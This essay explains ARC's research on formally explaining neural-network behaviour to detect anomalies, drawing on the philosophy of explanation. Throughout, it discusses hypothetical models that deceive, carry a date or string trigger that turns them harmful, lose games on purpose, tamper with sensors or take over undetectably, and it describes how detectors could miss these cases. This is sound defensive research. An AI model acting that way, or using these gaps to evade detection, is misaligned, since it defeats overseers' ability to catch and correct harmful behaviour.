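*Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* argues for this standard and treats the search for explanations as the main technical risk in ARC's plan. Once we have a formal way to score explanations, we can search for good ones automatically, just as we search for good weights in training. If an explanation needs no more parameters than the model, we might build it during training by changing it slightly each time the weights change slightly. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so the explanation could be very large and still be feasible to find.

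An explanation can be larger than the system it explains. ARC gives the example of the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to their neighbours. The rules take perhaps 200 bits to state, but a correlation between two places on the grid might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC argues that a pattern can produce a noticeable correlation only if it often arises by chance, so a search through random grids should find it about as quickly as it arises. ARC had no proof that something similar holds for neural networks, and no clear counterexample.

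If the search is intractable, there may also be no efficient way to distinguish actions that keep people safe from actions that only make them appear safe. In that case, we couldn't train a model to tell them apart even with perfect labels for the training examples.

Another obstacle is that somebody could scramble a finished network so thoroughly that nobody could feasibly learn more from its code than from its outputs. The 2026 overview from the Alignment Research Center therefore proposes watching training and recording structure as it enters the weights. This wouldn't help with a model whose training nobody had watched.

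### Facts with no explanation inside the model

The former ARC researcher worries most that explanations of real models have to rest on facts we can't explain from the weights. For example, GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of American history, so anyone explaining the model has to accept as a brute fact that one name usually follows the other. But then we need a reason not to accept "the model behaves well when we ask it to" in the same way, since doing so would leave deception unexplained.

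Searching for deeper explanations also has a drawback. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has not learned a theory that connects the two. A search that rewards economical explanations would favor deriving both facts from gravity. It could devote all its effort to physics the model has never learned and never reach the part of the model that determines whether it deceives us.

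ARC replies by distinguishing a model's computation from the data it receives. Everything the model computes should have an explanation, and we should accept brute facts only about where its inputs come from. For example, we should be able to work out how often a chess program wins from a given position by analysing the rules, the program and its opponent, without playing any games. But we have to look at data to learn how many people will ask a chatbot for help with homework.

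The Alignment Research Center overview gives a reason to treat the model and the data differently. Training has strongly optimized a model's parameters to look good to us, and perhaps to fool us, but nothing has optimized the facts of nature in this way. It therefore seems safer to rely on samples when learning about the data than when learning about the model. This argument is less convincing when other AI systems write many of the inputs.

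Christiano also argues that we should prefer simple brute facts. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, and only a tiny part of a model's parameters represents it. But "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, because stating it precisely means specifying the model. If we preferred simple brute facts, we would look for an explanation of the good behaviour instead of assuming it.

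This answers the objection in principle, but its success in practice depends on whether a search can reliably separate facts about the data from facts about the computation. Nobody has shown that a search can do this on a realistic model. By spring 2026, ARC thought it had reduced the problem to a series of specific technical questions, but it had spent very little time on the details.

### The programme in 2026

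ARC now concentrates on a narrower, testable goal, which Neyman calls the matching sampling principle. Roughly, the principle is that for every kind of network there should be a deductive method that, given a good explanation of the network's structure, estimates the average output at least as accurately as random sampling with the same amount of computation.

Knowing a system's structure can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a rare event. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. We would need about 10¹⁸ random samples to estimate its probability directly. If we know that the conditions are independent, we can estimate the probability of each from about a million samples and multiply the three results.

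Because the method must be deductive, Neyman's estimator should not extrapolate from samples. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, and a simple heuristic argument suggests that its average output is 0. We then run it on 100 inputs and it returns 1 every time. Extrapolating from the sample would give an average close to 1, but the estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, because it has no argument that connects those 100 inputs to the others. If the network does always return 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation of why, and the estimator should change its output only when given that explanation. This would be useful against a model that behaves well whenever it is tested, since good behaviour in tests would not count as evidence about untested inputs.

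The programme's main concrete result so far concerns networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) used cumulant propagation to estimate a network's average output without running any inputs through it. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a basic neural network in which every neuron in a layer connects to every neuron in the next. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their best methods beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computing budget, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. They also proved that, for networks of fixed depth with certain activation functions, their method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the width, for small enough target errors. The advantage grew as the estimated events became rarer.

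This is good evidence that deductive estimates can compete with sampling. But networks with random weights haven't learned anything, so the method didn't have to explain any learned structure. Finding such explanations is the riskier of Christiano's two bets. In the discussion below *Returning to ARC*, ARC acknowledges that it can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks. It would regard explaining AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks, as a huge milestone. ARC has started a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve its methods for random networks. Christiano expects that if the programme is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

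A good estimator might also catch some misbehaviour without the rule about dropping reasons. If a chess program lost certain games on purpose, the estimator would never show that the program wasn't trying, but its estimate of the program's chance of winning would fall in those games. Similarly, we could estimate the probability that people would find something that looked horribly wrong if they investigated what a model was doing. This estimate should rise sharply when the model starts trying to take over. The approach fails if the model could take over in a way that no investigation would reveal. ARC concedes that it would then have to return to the harder problem of referring to the causes of our observations, not just the observations themselves.

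## The flagpole, or explanations that run from effect to cause

A standard of explanation has to distinguish causes from effects in order to refer to the causes of our observations. Derivation alone can't do this, because when two facts reliably go together, we can usually derive either from the other. The philosopher Sylvain Bromberger made this problem famous in the 1960s with the example of a flagpole.

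Suppose a 10-metre flagpole stands on level ground and the sun is 30° above the horizon. Because light travels in straight lines, the length of the shadow is the height divided by the tangent of the angle, or about 17.3 metres. This derivation explains the shadow's length. We can also derive the pole's height from the shadow's length and the sun's angle. The second derivation uses the same law and true premises, so it meets all of Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions. Yet hardly anyone would say that the pole is 10 metres tall because its shadow is 17.3 metres long. Philosophers call this difference explanatory asymmetry.

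Salmon's *The Second Decade (1958-67)* lists the flagpole among several standard counterexamples to Hempel's account. Another is a barometer whose reading drops sharply before a storm. Even if a storm always followed such a drop, the drop wouldn't explain the storm, because the state of the atmosphere causes both.

Requiring the explaining facts to come before the event they explain wouldn't solve the whole problem. It would help with lunar eclipses, which we can calculate from either earlier or later positions of the sun, earth and moon, though only the calculation from earlier positions seems to explain the eclipse. But it would still let a falling barometer explain a storm, because the barometer falls before the storm arrives. Hempel considered a rule about timing and declined to add one.

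### From the camera to the diamond

Applying the flagpole example to a detector is our own step. In the two-sensor example, a diamond is present in 0.5/0.505, or about 99%, of the cases where the camera shows one. That probability is high enough for Hempel's statistical form of explanation, under which we could say, "The diamond is there because the camera shows it."

Suppose a detector stores this as the normal explanation. To test whether it applies to a new input, the detector checks the premise that the camera shows a diamond. If a thief has taken the diamond and tampered with the camera, the premise is still true, so the explanation still seems to apply and the detector misses the theft. The reverse explanation, "The camera shows a diamond because one is there," has a premise that the theft makes false, so a detector that could check that premise would raise an alarm.

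"The scale reports a diamond because the camera does" has the same flaw as the barometer explanation, since it treats one effect of a common cause as the cause of the other. When the camera reports a diamond, the scale does too in 0.50005/0.505 of cases, which is also about 99%. A detector that relied on this explanation would notice if a thief tampered with the camera alone, because the scale would no longer agree, but it would miss a thief who tampered with both.

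A larger trusted set wouldn't help. In a hypothetical vault where camera reports create diamonds, the camera could report a diamond 50.5% of the time, with a diamond then appearing in about 99% of those cases and in no others. The scale would respond to the diamond as usual. With the exact fraction in place of 99%, every combination of readings and contents would occur exactly as often as in the real vault. More generally, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a common cause with two effects can imply the same statistical relations as a chain in which one thing causes the next.

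We can tell the two vaults apart by intervening on the camera. In the real vault, forcing the camera to show a diamond doesn't create a diamond or affect the scale.

| Proposed explanation | How often it holds when we observe the first fact | How often it holds when we bring about the first fact |
|---|---|---|
| A diamond is there, so the camera reports one | 100% | 100% |
| The camera reports a diamond, so one is there | 99% | 50% |
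| The camera reports a diamond, so the scale does | 99% | 50.5% |

Tampering with the camera is an intervention of this kind, because something other than a diamond then causes the camera to report one. A thief could exploit an explanation that fails under tampering, so the owner should test the explanation this way before trusting the detector.

But the intervention has to be the right one, and Kitcher points out that choosing it already takes some knowledge of causes. Suppose two billiard balls collide on a transparent table under a lamp, and their shadows meet on the floor below. Both balls change direction, and so do their shadows. Comparing this with runs in which the balls miss each other suggests that the shadows changed direction because they met, since shadows that never meet carry straight on. Salmon proposed a better experiment, in which the balls still collide but a light under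 the table removes one of the shadows. The other shadow still changes direction. Kitcher agrees that this is the right experiment, but argues that we can tell it is only because we already know how shadows work.

We could make the same mistake in the vault by taking the diamond out, which is the most obvious way to blank the camera's picture. The scale's reading would change too, so the camera would appear to control the scale.

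### Laws and patterns that work in both directions

Hempel's covering-law account was supposed to explain causal claims in terms of laws, so it can't rule out the shadow as an explanation of the flagpole on the grounds that shadows don't cause flagpoles. The law connecting the pole and its shadow lets us calculate either from the other. Without an unexplained notion of cause, the account therefore has no way to reject the camera as an explanation of the diamond.

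Bromberger tried to repair the account while still relying on laws. We can calculate a pendulum's period from the length of its string, or the length from the period, but only the length explains the period. Bromberger noticed that "No pendulum swings with this period unless its string has this length" is true, but "No pendulum has a string of this length unless it swings with this period" is false, because a pendulum with the same string may be hanging still. Roughly, he proposed that one fact explains another only if there is a true law of the first form, with the explaining fact after "unless". According to Salmon, Paul Teller showed in 1974 that the proposal fails even for the cases Bromberger meant it to cover.

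It would also fail on our trusted set. Both sensors report every diamond, and the curator has removed all the double errors, so "There is no diamond in the vault unless both sensors report one" and its converse both hold without exception. Bromberger's test works for the pendulum because we know about pendulums that aren't moving. The vault's equivalent would be a diamond in front of a switched-off camera, and a trusted set may contain no such case.

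Kitcher tries to derive the direction of explanation from unification. Scientists explain the sizes of all sorts of things, from flagpoles to stars and mountain ranges, by what he calls the origin-and-development pattern. It starts with how an object came into existence and adds whatever has changed it since. A flagpole has the height it does because its designer intended that height and the pole has hardly changed. Adding a pattern that derives heights from shadows would give us one more pattern and no new conclusions. If we used the shadow pattern instead, we would lose conclusions, because objects in the dark have no shadows. Either change would make our beliefs less unified, so on Kitcher's account the shadow doesn't explain the height.

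Kitcher considers the reply that even a tower in the dark has a disposition to cast a certain shadow if somebody lights it. To match the range of the origin-and-development pattern, we would need similar dispositions for everything else that has a size. A pane of glass would cast a shadow if somebody covered it with something opaque, and an embryo's gut would cast one if somebody unrolled it. Kitcher says only an artificial predicate, which his rules forbid, could combine all these dispositions into one property.

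In the vault, the origin-and-development pattern gives the explanation we want, which is that the diamond is there because somebody put it there and nobody has taken it away. But we can use this pattern only if we know the diamond's history. Gijsbers points out that we may know the length of a flagpole's shadow without knowing anything about the pole's origin, in which case the shadow pattern does give us a new conclusion. Our trusted set is similar because it records what was in the vault and what the sensors reported, but not how the diamond got there.

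Counting the facts we have to take for granted doesn't help either. On the 5,000 trusted inputs with a diamond, we can take the diamond's presence on each input as given and derive 10,000 sensor readings. But if we take the camera's 5,000 readings as given instead, we can also derive 10,000 facts, 5,000 about the diamond and 5,000 about the scale's readings. Mulnix (2011), in *Explanatory Unification and Scientific Understanding*, quotes Gerhard Schurz conceding that when one event happens exactly when another does, explaining either by the other unifies our knowledge equally well. Schurz and Lambert's version of the account therefore includes a theory of causes and gives extra credit to arguments that go from cause to effect. A detector's designer could do the same, but would have to supply the theory of causes.

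Barnes (1992), in *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry*, raises an objection to Kitcher that holds even if we know an object's full history. Newton's laws are the same forwards and backwards in time, so we can derive the planets' future positions from their present ones, or the reverse. Both kinds of derivation use the same laws and the same kinds of premises, and they are equally numerous. Gijsbers generalizes this into a pattern that rivals Kitcher's. The rival pattern, which he calls end-and-regression, starts with an object's final state and works back through its changes to derive what the object was like earlier.

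One could reply that fundamental physics gives no reason to prefer either direction. Kitcher doesn't give this reply, because he claims to recover our ordinary judgments about causes. The owner of a diamond can't rely on it either, because a detector that treats the two directions alike will accept the camera's report as the reason the diamond is there.

Todd Jones gave a more promising reply in 1995, which Mulnix endorses. Jones argued that forward-looking patterns belong to a larger family, which includes origin-and-development patterns, and that this family yields more conclusions than any backward-looking one. Part of the reason is that entropy increases. On the everyday scale, events gradually destroy the traces of what came before, so we often can't work out the past from what remains. This seems right about most of the world but doesn't help much in the vault, where people install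 sensors so that a diamond leaves a clear and immediate trace. As long as nobody tampers with the camera, we can infer the diamond from the picture almost as reliably as we can infer the picture from the diamond.

### When a model computes the cause from the effect

The flagpole is much easier for the mechanistic account, because the shadow played no part in making the pole 10 metres tall. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses the flagpole and the barometer to illustrate that explanation follows causes more closely than our ability to predict. It also reports that mechanists disagree about what causation is. Those who rely on regularities still have to explain where the direction of causation comes from.

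We can tell which way explanations run in a neural network without settling that dispute, because the network computes in a known order. During a single forward pass, a change in layer 10 can affect layer 20, but not the reverse. A language model takes the words it has already written as input, but each new word still depends only on earlier ones. So when we ask whether one internal value helped produce another, we at least know which came first.

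However, a model may not compute things in the order they happen in the world. For example, two models might both predict what the camera will show over the next hour. The first receives a description of the vault and of the plan for guarding it. It works out whether the diamond will be there, and then what the camera will show. Its computation goes from cause to effect, as events in the vault do. The second model receives the last minute of footage. It works out from this whether the diamond is there, and then predicts the next hour of footage. The first part of its computation goes from effect to cause.

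In the second model, "the model represents a diamond as being there because the footage shows one" is a correct mechanistic explanation. If we replace the footage with pictures of an empty vault, the model stops representing a diamond. But replacing the camera's picture in the real vault neither creates nor removes a diamond, so that intervention refutes the similar-looking explanation "the diamond is there because the footage shows one." Both results are correct because the first explanation is about the model's representation of the diamond and the second is about the diamond itself.

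Suppose a thief takes the diamond and starts feeding the camera a recording before that last minute of footage begins. If the recording is good enough, the second model will represent a diamond as present, using the same parts in the same way as on the trusted set. Even a detector that follows the mechanism perfectly will pass the output. The standard of explanation isn't at fault, because nothing in the model's computation distinguishes the theft from an ordinary night. Christiano's proposal depends on the model representing the footage as fake.

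The case is harder when the model does represent the tampering but we misread one of its variables. On the trusted set, a variable that means "a diamond is in the vault" is on in almost exactly the same cases as one that means "the camera will show a diamond". If we find the second and take it for the first, we make the flagpole mistake inside the network, by treating a representation of the effect as a representation of the cause. The variable will be on during the theft, so the detector will report that the diamond is safe.

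Christiano's 2022 post for the Alignment Research Center suggests a way to narrow this down. If there is only one sensor and we define safety as the normal reason for its reading, we can't distinguish the diamond being safe from any other step on the path to that reading. If there are two, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond, we can trace both readings back to the first point where their causal histories meet. In a network, this means looking for a variable that affects the predictions of both readings. A variable for what the camera will show should affect only the prediction of the camera's reading, so the test would exclude it.

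The test wouldn't exclude a variable that means "both sensors will report a diamond" if the model computed one before predicting the two readings. To exclude such a variable, we would have to look at what turns it on, which means tracing back towards the model's inputs. Christiano wrote in 2022 that ARC had mostly set the two-sensor idea aside until it understood more about how its explanations would work.

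A model might also work as in the barometer example, by predicting the camera's reading and using the same prediction for the scale. The explanation "the model predicts a report from the scale because it predicts one from the camera" would then be true of the model, even though the camera's report does not cause the scale's report in the vault. The model in our running example can't work this way, because it predicts both readings correctly. A model that copied would be wrong on the 0.99% of inputs where exactly one sensor reports a diamond, though a real model with that error rate might still look very good in testing.

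### The tower built for its shadow

Bas van Fraassen thought that the direction of explanation depends on context. In a story he told in 1980, somebody has designed a tower to cast a shadow of a certain length. If we ask why the tower is so tall, it seems reasonable to answer that a shorter one wouldn't have cast that shadow. For van Fraassen, an explanation answers a question, and the context determines both which alternatives the questioner has in mind and what sort of connection counts as relevant. The shadow can therefore explain the height in some contexts, even though it is explained by the height in others.

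Kitcher and Salmon replied that even in this story, the builder's wish for the shadow explains the height, not the shadow itself. The builder had that wish before the tower or the shadow existed. Mentioning the shadow is a way of telling us about the builder's plans. Kitcher says a complete answer would derive the height from those plans, their success and the fact that the tower has stayed as it was built.

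They also object that van Fraassen puts no limits on which connections count as relevant. Someone could define a relation of "astral influence" and use it to explain the time of a person's death by the positions of the stars. Van Fraassen can answer that modern science doesn't accept such a relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this answer gives little guidance when scientists agree that a theory is true but disagree about whether it explains something.

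Kitcher and Salmon's reply seems right, and a detector needs something like it. "Because the camera shows it" is a good answer to "How do you know the diamond is there?" A standard that changed with the question would let this answer also count as the reason the diamond is there, and tampering with the camera could then pass as normal.

Like the tower's builder, the robber who swaps the diamond for a fake makes an object to produce a particular effect. In Christiano's description, the robber notes what the diamond looks like and makes an object that reflects light in essentially the same way. Normally, the picture looks as it does because of the object in the vault, and nobody chose that object to produce the picture. In the robbery, the robber made the fake to get a certain picture. Causes still come before their effects, because the robber's wish came before the fake. But a full explanation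 of the picture now includes somebody's wish for that picture, which it didn't on the trusted set.

Wishes and purposes are less useful for explaining a model's outputs. Christiano suggests calling an explanation from a model's training "teleological" and one from its weights and inputs "mechanistic". He argues that the weights "screen off" the training process, meaning that once we know the weights, the training history makes no further difference to what the model will do. Similarly, once we know the tower's height and the sun's position, we learn nothing more about the shadow from the builder's wish. We need the wish only to explain the tower's height, just as we need the training history only to explain the weights.

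If a model has purposes, they remain relevant despite screening off. A model that chooses actions may represent the footage it is aiming for and work back to an action that would produce it. The weights and inputs are then still enough to explain the action, but the explanation includes the goal as a step computed before the action. The goal plays the same role as the builder's wish, and researchers can look for it in the model and change it.

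It also suggests an experiment in which we edit the model's input to describe one camera as switched off and see how the plan changes. A model that aims only at the footage no longer has a reason to tamper with that camera, so any such step should disappear from its plan, while a model that aims to keep the diamond in the vault still has a reason to lock the door.

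## The hexed salt, or explanations that cite what makes no difference

Deriving a flagpole's height from its shadow doesn't explain the height, because the derivation runs from effect to cause. A derivation that runs in the right direction can still fail to explain a result if it cites something that makes no difference to it. Suppose a magician casts a dissolving spell on some table salt and puts it in water, where it dissolves. All table salt under this spell dissolves in water, so the result follows from a true generalisation and the facts that the salt was under the spell and put in water. But the spell doesn't explain why the salt dissolved, because table salt dissolves in water without it.

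The example comes from *Salmon's Paper* (Kyburg, 1965), Henry Kyburg's published comments on a paper Salmon presented in 1963. Salmon had already noticed that, on Hempel's statistical form of explanation, taking vitamin C would explain why somebody got over a cold within a week, although nearly all colds clear up within a week anyway. He thought only statistical explanations had this problem until Kyburg's example showed that deductive ones have it too. *Statistical Explanation* (Salmon, 1971) added the case of John Jones, who regularly takes his wife's birth control pills and doesn't become pregnant. No man who regularly takes the pills becomes pregnant, so Hempel's account lets the pills explain why Jones doesn't.

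Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions don't exclude these arguments. They require the law to be essential to the argument, and in Kyburg's it is, since nothing else connects the salt to its dissolving. It is also hard to deny that the generalisation is a law because, unlike the one about the bald school board, it correctly implies that any sample we hex tomorrow will dissolve.

### Statistical relevance

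Salmon argued that irrelevant facts are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". If premises imply a conclusion, they still imply it after we add another premise. But an explanation has to cite what made a difference to the outcome.

His statistical-relevance model tries to define this with probabilities alone. Within a reference class A, a property C is relevant to an outcome B if

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

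The table below applies this test to the two examples. All probabilities other than 0 and 1 are invented. A property is irrelevant within a class if the probability is the same with and without it.

| Reference class | Property | Outcome | Probability with the property | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | takes the pills | pregnant within a year | 0 | 0 |
| Women | takes the pills | pregnant within a year | 0.01 | 0.2 |
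| Samples of table salt | has a spell on it | dissolves | 1 | 1 |
| Samples of any substance | is table salt | dissolves | 1 | 0.4 |

To explain why a member of A has B, Salmon divides A by relevant properties until each class is homogeneous, meaning that no further relevant division is possible. The explanation gives the probability of B in each class and the class to which the member belongs. Salmon puts each member in the broadest homogeneous class that contains it, so Jones belongs with all men, and a class of only the men who take birth control pills would be too narrow. Hempel had added a rule in 1965 against using classes that are too broad, but it still allowed classes that are too narrow.

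The comparison is fair only if the magician chooses samples without regard to whether they dissolve. If he cast spells only on salt and sugar, spells would look highly relevant to whether a substance dissolves.

### Two conditions that never vary

Irrelevant conditions can also cause trouble for a detector. We show this by combining two examples that Xu discussed with Filan, though the combination and the conclusions we draw from it are our own. The first example is the model that checks each day whether it is before day 50 and turns harmful from day 50 on. The second is the year, which stays the same throughout training and changes afterwards.

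Suppose day 1 is 15 November 2023. The owner builds a trusted set of 10,000 inputs, 250 from each of the first 40 days. The year changes to 2024 on day 48, which has no effect on the model's behavior. On day 50, 3 January, the check fails and the model turns harmful.

On every trusted input, the model behaves well, the year is 2023 and the check passes. We could explain the good behaviour by citing either condition, both or neither. If the detector raises an alarm whenever a condition in the explanation becomes false, we get these results:

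| Conditions in the explanation | Days 41–47 | Days 48–49 | Day 50 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | passes | passes | missed anomaly |
| The year | passes | false alarm | correct alarm |
| The day check | passes | passes | correct alarm |
| Both | passes | false alarm | correct alarm |

Only the explanation that cites the day check alone gets everything right. The explanation that cites only the year produces an alarm on day 50 by luck, because the detector has been flagging everything since day 48. If the owner has investigated those alarms, found nothing wrong and set the detector to accept 2024, it will miss the anomaly on day 50.

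We can't tell from the trusted data which explanation to use. A second model that ignores the day and turns harmful as soon as the year is 2024 would produce exactly the same 10,000 records as the first. Any method that uses only those records has to give the same explanation for both models, so it will be wrong about at least one. Collecting a million inputs from the same 40 days wouldn't help, because both conditions would be true on all of them.

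### Accounts that keep both conditions or drop both

The covering-law account accepts both. In our example, "This model behaves well on every input before day 50" is true, and so is "This model behaves well on every input before 2024", because day 50 falls in 2024. We can derive the good behaviour on any trusted input from either statement, or from a longer one that mentions both conditions. Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions don't exclude the year, just as they don't exclude the spell.

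Kitcher's unification account does exclude the spell, for the same reason it excludes the flagpole's shadow. Chemists already derive the fact that salt dissolves from its molecular structure. The same pattern of argument covers salt with or without a spell, so a pattern about spells would add nothing.

Kitcher then considers a harder version. Presumably all salt is hexable, meaning that a magician could cast a spell on it, even though not all salt is hexed. A pattern about hexable salt therefore covers every sample, and we could add "hexable" to every derivation in chemistry without losing any conclusions. Kitcher answers that a condition true of everything is an idle clause, like adding that each object is identical to itself, and that we should simplify our derivations by leaving it out.

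Kitcher's rule of removing idle clauses works for the salt but not for the day check. If our beliefs cover only the trusted inputs and the model's behaviour on them, "the year is 2023" and "the day is before 50" are both true of every trusted input, so the rule removes both and the detector misses the anomaly. We can safely drop "hexable" because we expect it to be true of every sample we will ever meet, but we have no such reason to expect that every input will come before day 50.

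Other measures of simplicity have the same effect. Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge whether an explanation E is hard to vary by the score

hv(E) = log(probability of the observed data given E) − complexity of E

"The model always behaves well" gives the trusted behaviour a probability of 1, whose logarithm is 0. Adding either condition can't improve on that, but it makes the explanation more complex, so the score goes down. Success on new data wouldn't show that the day check belongs in the explanation until somebody had data from day 50.

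Statistical relevance drops both conditions too. If the check passes on every trusted input, then "trusted inputs on which the check passes" is the same class as "trusted inputs", so the probability of good behaviour can't differ between them. The same is true of the year. No property can be relevant within this trusted set, even one that varies, such as the day of the week, because the model behaves well on every input in the set. The set is therefore homogeneous. Salmon recognised that we may fail to divide a class only because we don't know which property to use, and he called such a class epistemically homogeneous. All of the model's inputs, past and future, form such a class for an owner who has seen only the first 40 days.

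Salmon's method gives the right answer if the record is long enough. Suppose the owner runs the model until day 60, with the same number of inputs each day:

| Inputs | Share with good behaviour |
|---|---|
| All 60 days | 49/60, or 82% |
| 2023 | 47/47, or 100% |
| 2024 | 2/13, or 15% |
| 2024, before day 50 | 2/2, or 100% |
| Day 50 or later | 0/11, or 0% |

The year makes no further difference once we know that an input came before day 50, although it now looks highly relevant because all the harmful days fall in 2024. In Salmon's terms, the day check screens off the year, and he requires us to drop any property that another screens off. The broadest class of inputs on which the model always behaves well is "before day 50, in any year". Citing this class avoids false alarms on day 48 and on day 41, which is later than any day in the trusted set. But the owner can get this record only by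 letting the model do harm for 11 days.

### Chalk on the cue ball

By 1984 Salmon had concluded that statistical relevance wasn't enough, and he turned to causal processes, which he identified by their ability to carry a mark. Hitchcock (1995), in *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance*, points out that this theory doesn't even rule out the spell as an explanation. If the magician touches the salt with a wand, the wand and the salt interact, just as John Jones's body absorbs the pills. Tracing causal processes through the model doesn't tell us which condition matters either.

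Hitchcock's own example is a game of pool. A player puts blue chalk on the tip of her cue and hits the cue ball, which knocks the eight ball into a corner pocket. The blow gives the cue ball momentum and a blue spot, and the ball carries both to the collision. Each is a mark in Salmon's sense, and either is enough to show that the moving ball is a causal process. But only the momentum helps explain why the eight ball went in.

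Salmon revised the theory in 1994 to require that a causal process carry a conserved quantity. Hitchcock replied that the cue ball carries linear momentum, angular momentum and electric charge, which are all conserved, but that only linear momentum matters to the shot. In 1997 Salmon conceded that an explanation needs both causal processes and statistical relevance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that the combination is enough.

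It isn't enough for our detector. The year and the day are both in the model's input, and both can leave traces in its later layers, as the chalk and the blow both leave marks on the ball. A detector that looked for unfamiliar traces would find one on day 48 and raise a false alarm. If we also require statistical relevance within the trusted set, neither condition qualifies, and the detector misses day 50.

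### Trying the right value

Hitchcock notes that our judgments about relevance closely follow our judgments about what would have happened otherwise. The salt would have dissolved without the spell, and the eight ball would have gone in without the chalk. Woodward's account uses this idea by requiring an explanation to show how the outcome would have differed under different conditions. Citing the chalk wrongly suggests that the player would have missed without it.

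This test separates the two conditions. If we take a trusted input from day 30 and change the year to 2024, the model still behaves well. If we keep the year and change the day to 50, the model behaves harmfully. The explanation should therefore include the day but not the year, and we can learn this without waiting until January.

However, someone has to think of changing the day and change it by enough. An owner who tried every day from 41 to 49 would find nothing. Dates are an easy case, because anyone can run a model on a few hundred of them. If the model instead turned harmful when given one particular string of eight letters, a million random attempts would have about a 1 in 209,000 chance of including it, because there are about 209 billion such strings.

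We could avoid this search by intervening inside the network. If we find the variable that records whether the check passed, we can reverse it and see what the model does, without knowing which input would make the check fail. But we have to choose the new value ourselves, because causal scrubbing and the swaps used to test causal abstraction normally copy values from other runs. If all those runs come from the trusted set, the check passed in every one, so copying their values never makes the model turn harmful.

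### Minimal and complete circuits

Interpretability researchers can make the same two errors when they propose a circuit for a task. They call a circuit minimal if every component makes a difference to the task, and complete if it includes everything the network uses for the task. A circuit that isn't minimal may contain a component that, like the spell, makes no difference, and a detector based on it could raise false alarms. If the circuit is incomplete, it may lack the day check, and the detector would then miss the anomaly.

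Researchers test for either property by disabling components and seeing what changes, often by replacing a component's activity with its average over a dataset. Suppose that dataset is our trusted set, and that one component only records the result of the day check. Its activity is the same on all 10,000 inputs, so replacing it with its average changes nothing, and the component appears idle. A circuit without it will look complete, and a circuit with it won't look minimal, so both tests favour the explanation that misses the anomaly.

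Setting the component's activity to zero might work better, depending on how the network records the result. If 1 means the check passed and 0 means it failed, this makes the check fail and reveals the harmful behaviour. If the network uses the opposite code, nothing changes.

A network may also contain two copies of the check and behave well as long as either one passes. Disabling one copy then has no effect, so we have to disable components in groups to find such pairs. A circuit of 30 components has about a billion possible groups.

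### Stating that the check always passes

ARC's approach depends less on guessing the right value, because its explanations start from the weights. Anyone who derives the model's good behaviour from its weights will find the harmful branch, so the explanation needs Xu's step that the check always passes. That step is false on day 50.

The explanation doesn't have to mention the year, because we can follow the computation from the input to the good behaviour without knowing it. Mentioning the year wouldn't make the explanation invalid, since ARC's explanations are arguments too, and an irrelevant premise doesn't make an argument invalid. Surprise accounting should exclude it, because stating the year adds bits to the explanation without making anything less surprising. Stating that the check always passes also adds bits, but without that step we would have to allow for the harmful branch,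 and 10,000 good outputs in a row would be very surprising.

So economy removes the day check when we are explaining only a record of behaviour, but not when we have to derive that behaviour from the weights. On Kitcher's account, too, "before day 50" would no longer be unnecessary if our beliefs included the weights, because we would need it to work out which branch the model takes.

But this approach might also flag harmless constants, just as a detector that flags every new value would flag the new year. When Xu raised that example, Filan replied that a new year can have deep effects. He recalled that Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, argued with users who insisted that the year was 2023, which no user had told it in training.

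Under a narrower rule, we would flag only the constants that appear as steps in the explanation, so we would not flag the year in our example. But many models use the year. If a model writes letters and puts the date at the top, an explanation of the whole letter has to mention the year, and it will fail on 1 January. We can avoid this false alarm by explaining only the property we care about, such as whether the letter follows the customer's instructions. Xu similarly wants to look for anomalies in only some of what a model does.

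Some harmless constants will remain even then. Suppose the model also checks that each date is real and prints an error message if it isn't. All 10,000 trusted dates are real, so the model has always gone on to do its job. To explain why, we have to say that this second check always passes, just as we do for the first. When somebody types 31 February, that step of the explanation becomes false, and the detector raises an alarm over an error message.

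The date does make a difference here, so a better test of relevance wouldn't help. Each check leads to a branch that the model never took on the trusted set. A person can see that printing an error message is harmless, but the detector has only the trusted cases, and none of them includes an acceptable error. The owner could investigate the alarm and add the case to the trusted set, so that each harmless check would need investigating only once. Whether that is practical depends on how many such checks a real network contains, which nobody knows.

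## Good outputs that come about for a new reason

A detector flags the error message on 31 February, which is harmless, because the model has never produced one before. It can also flag far more valuable outputs, since people will often want a capable model to solve a problem that never came up in the trusted set. Whether it flags the solution depends on how finely it distinguishes between reasons.

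### Three ways for the diamond to look safe

Christiano's 2022 post for the Alignment Research Center lists three ways for the diamond to look safe: nobody tries to steal it, a clever defence stops a thief, or a robber takes it and tampers with the sensors. If nobody attempted a theft in the trusted set, the defence and the tampering account for none of the trusted behaviour, so under the ε rule the detector can drop either one, and it flags both. Christiano worries that anomaly detection may work too well here, because if the owner carries out only the plans that pass, the model can never defend the diamond in a new way.

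Vaniver, a commenter on this Alignment Research Center post, argued that we typically want things to happen for unusual reasons. If we ask a model to cure a cancer that nobody can yet cure, the trusted set contains no recoveries, so no cure can work for the normal reason.

The former ARC researcher who doubts that a betrayal would count as a new reason also gives a harder version of the clever defence. A robber builds a swarm of nanobots to steal the diamond. The AI system guarding it builds its own swarm, which shoots down the robber's. The diamond falls back into place without leaving the vault. No trusted case involved nanobots or the novel physics they rely on. The researcher finds it hard to believe that we could define the usual reason to include this defence but exclude tampering.

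Others at ARC agree that a detector based only on trusted examples would flag some harmless events, but expect these to be outlandish. The researcher expects an alarm whenever a robber brings a slightly different drill. This disagreement is hard to settle because ARC has no working algorithm to test.

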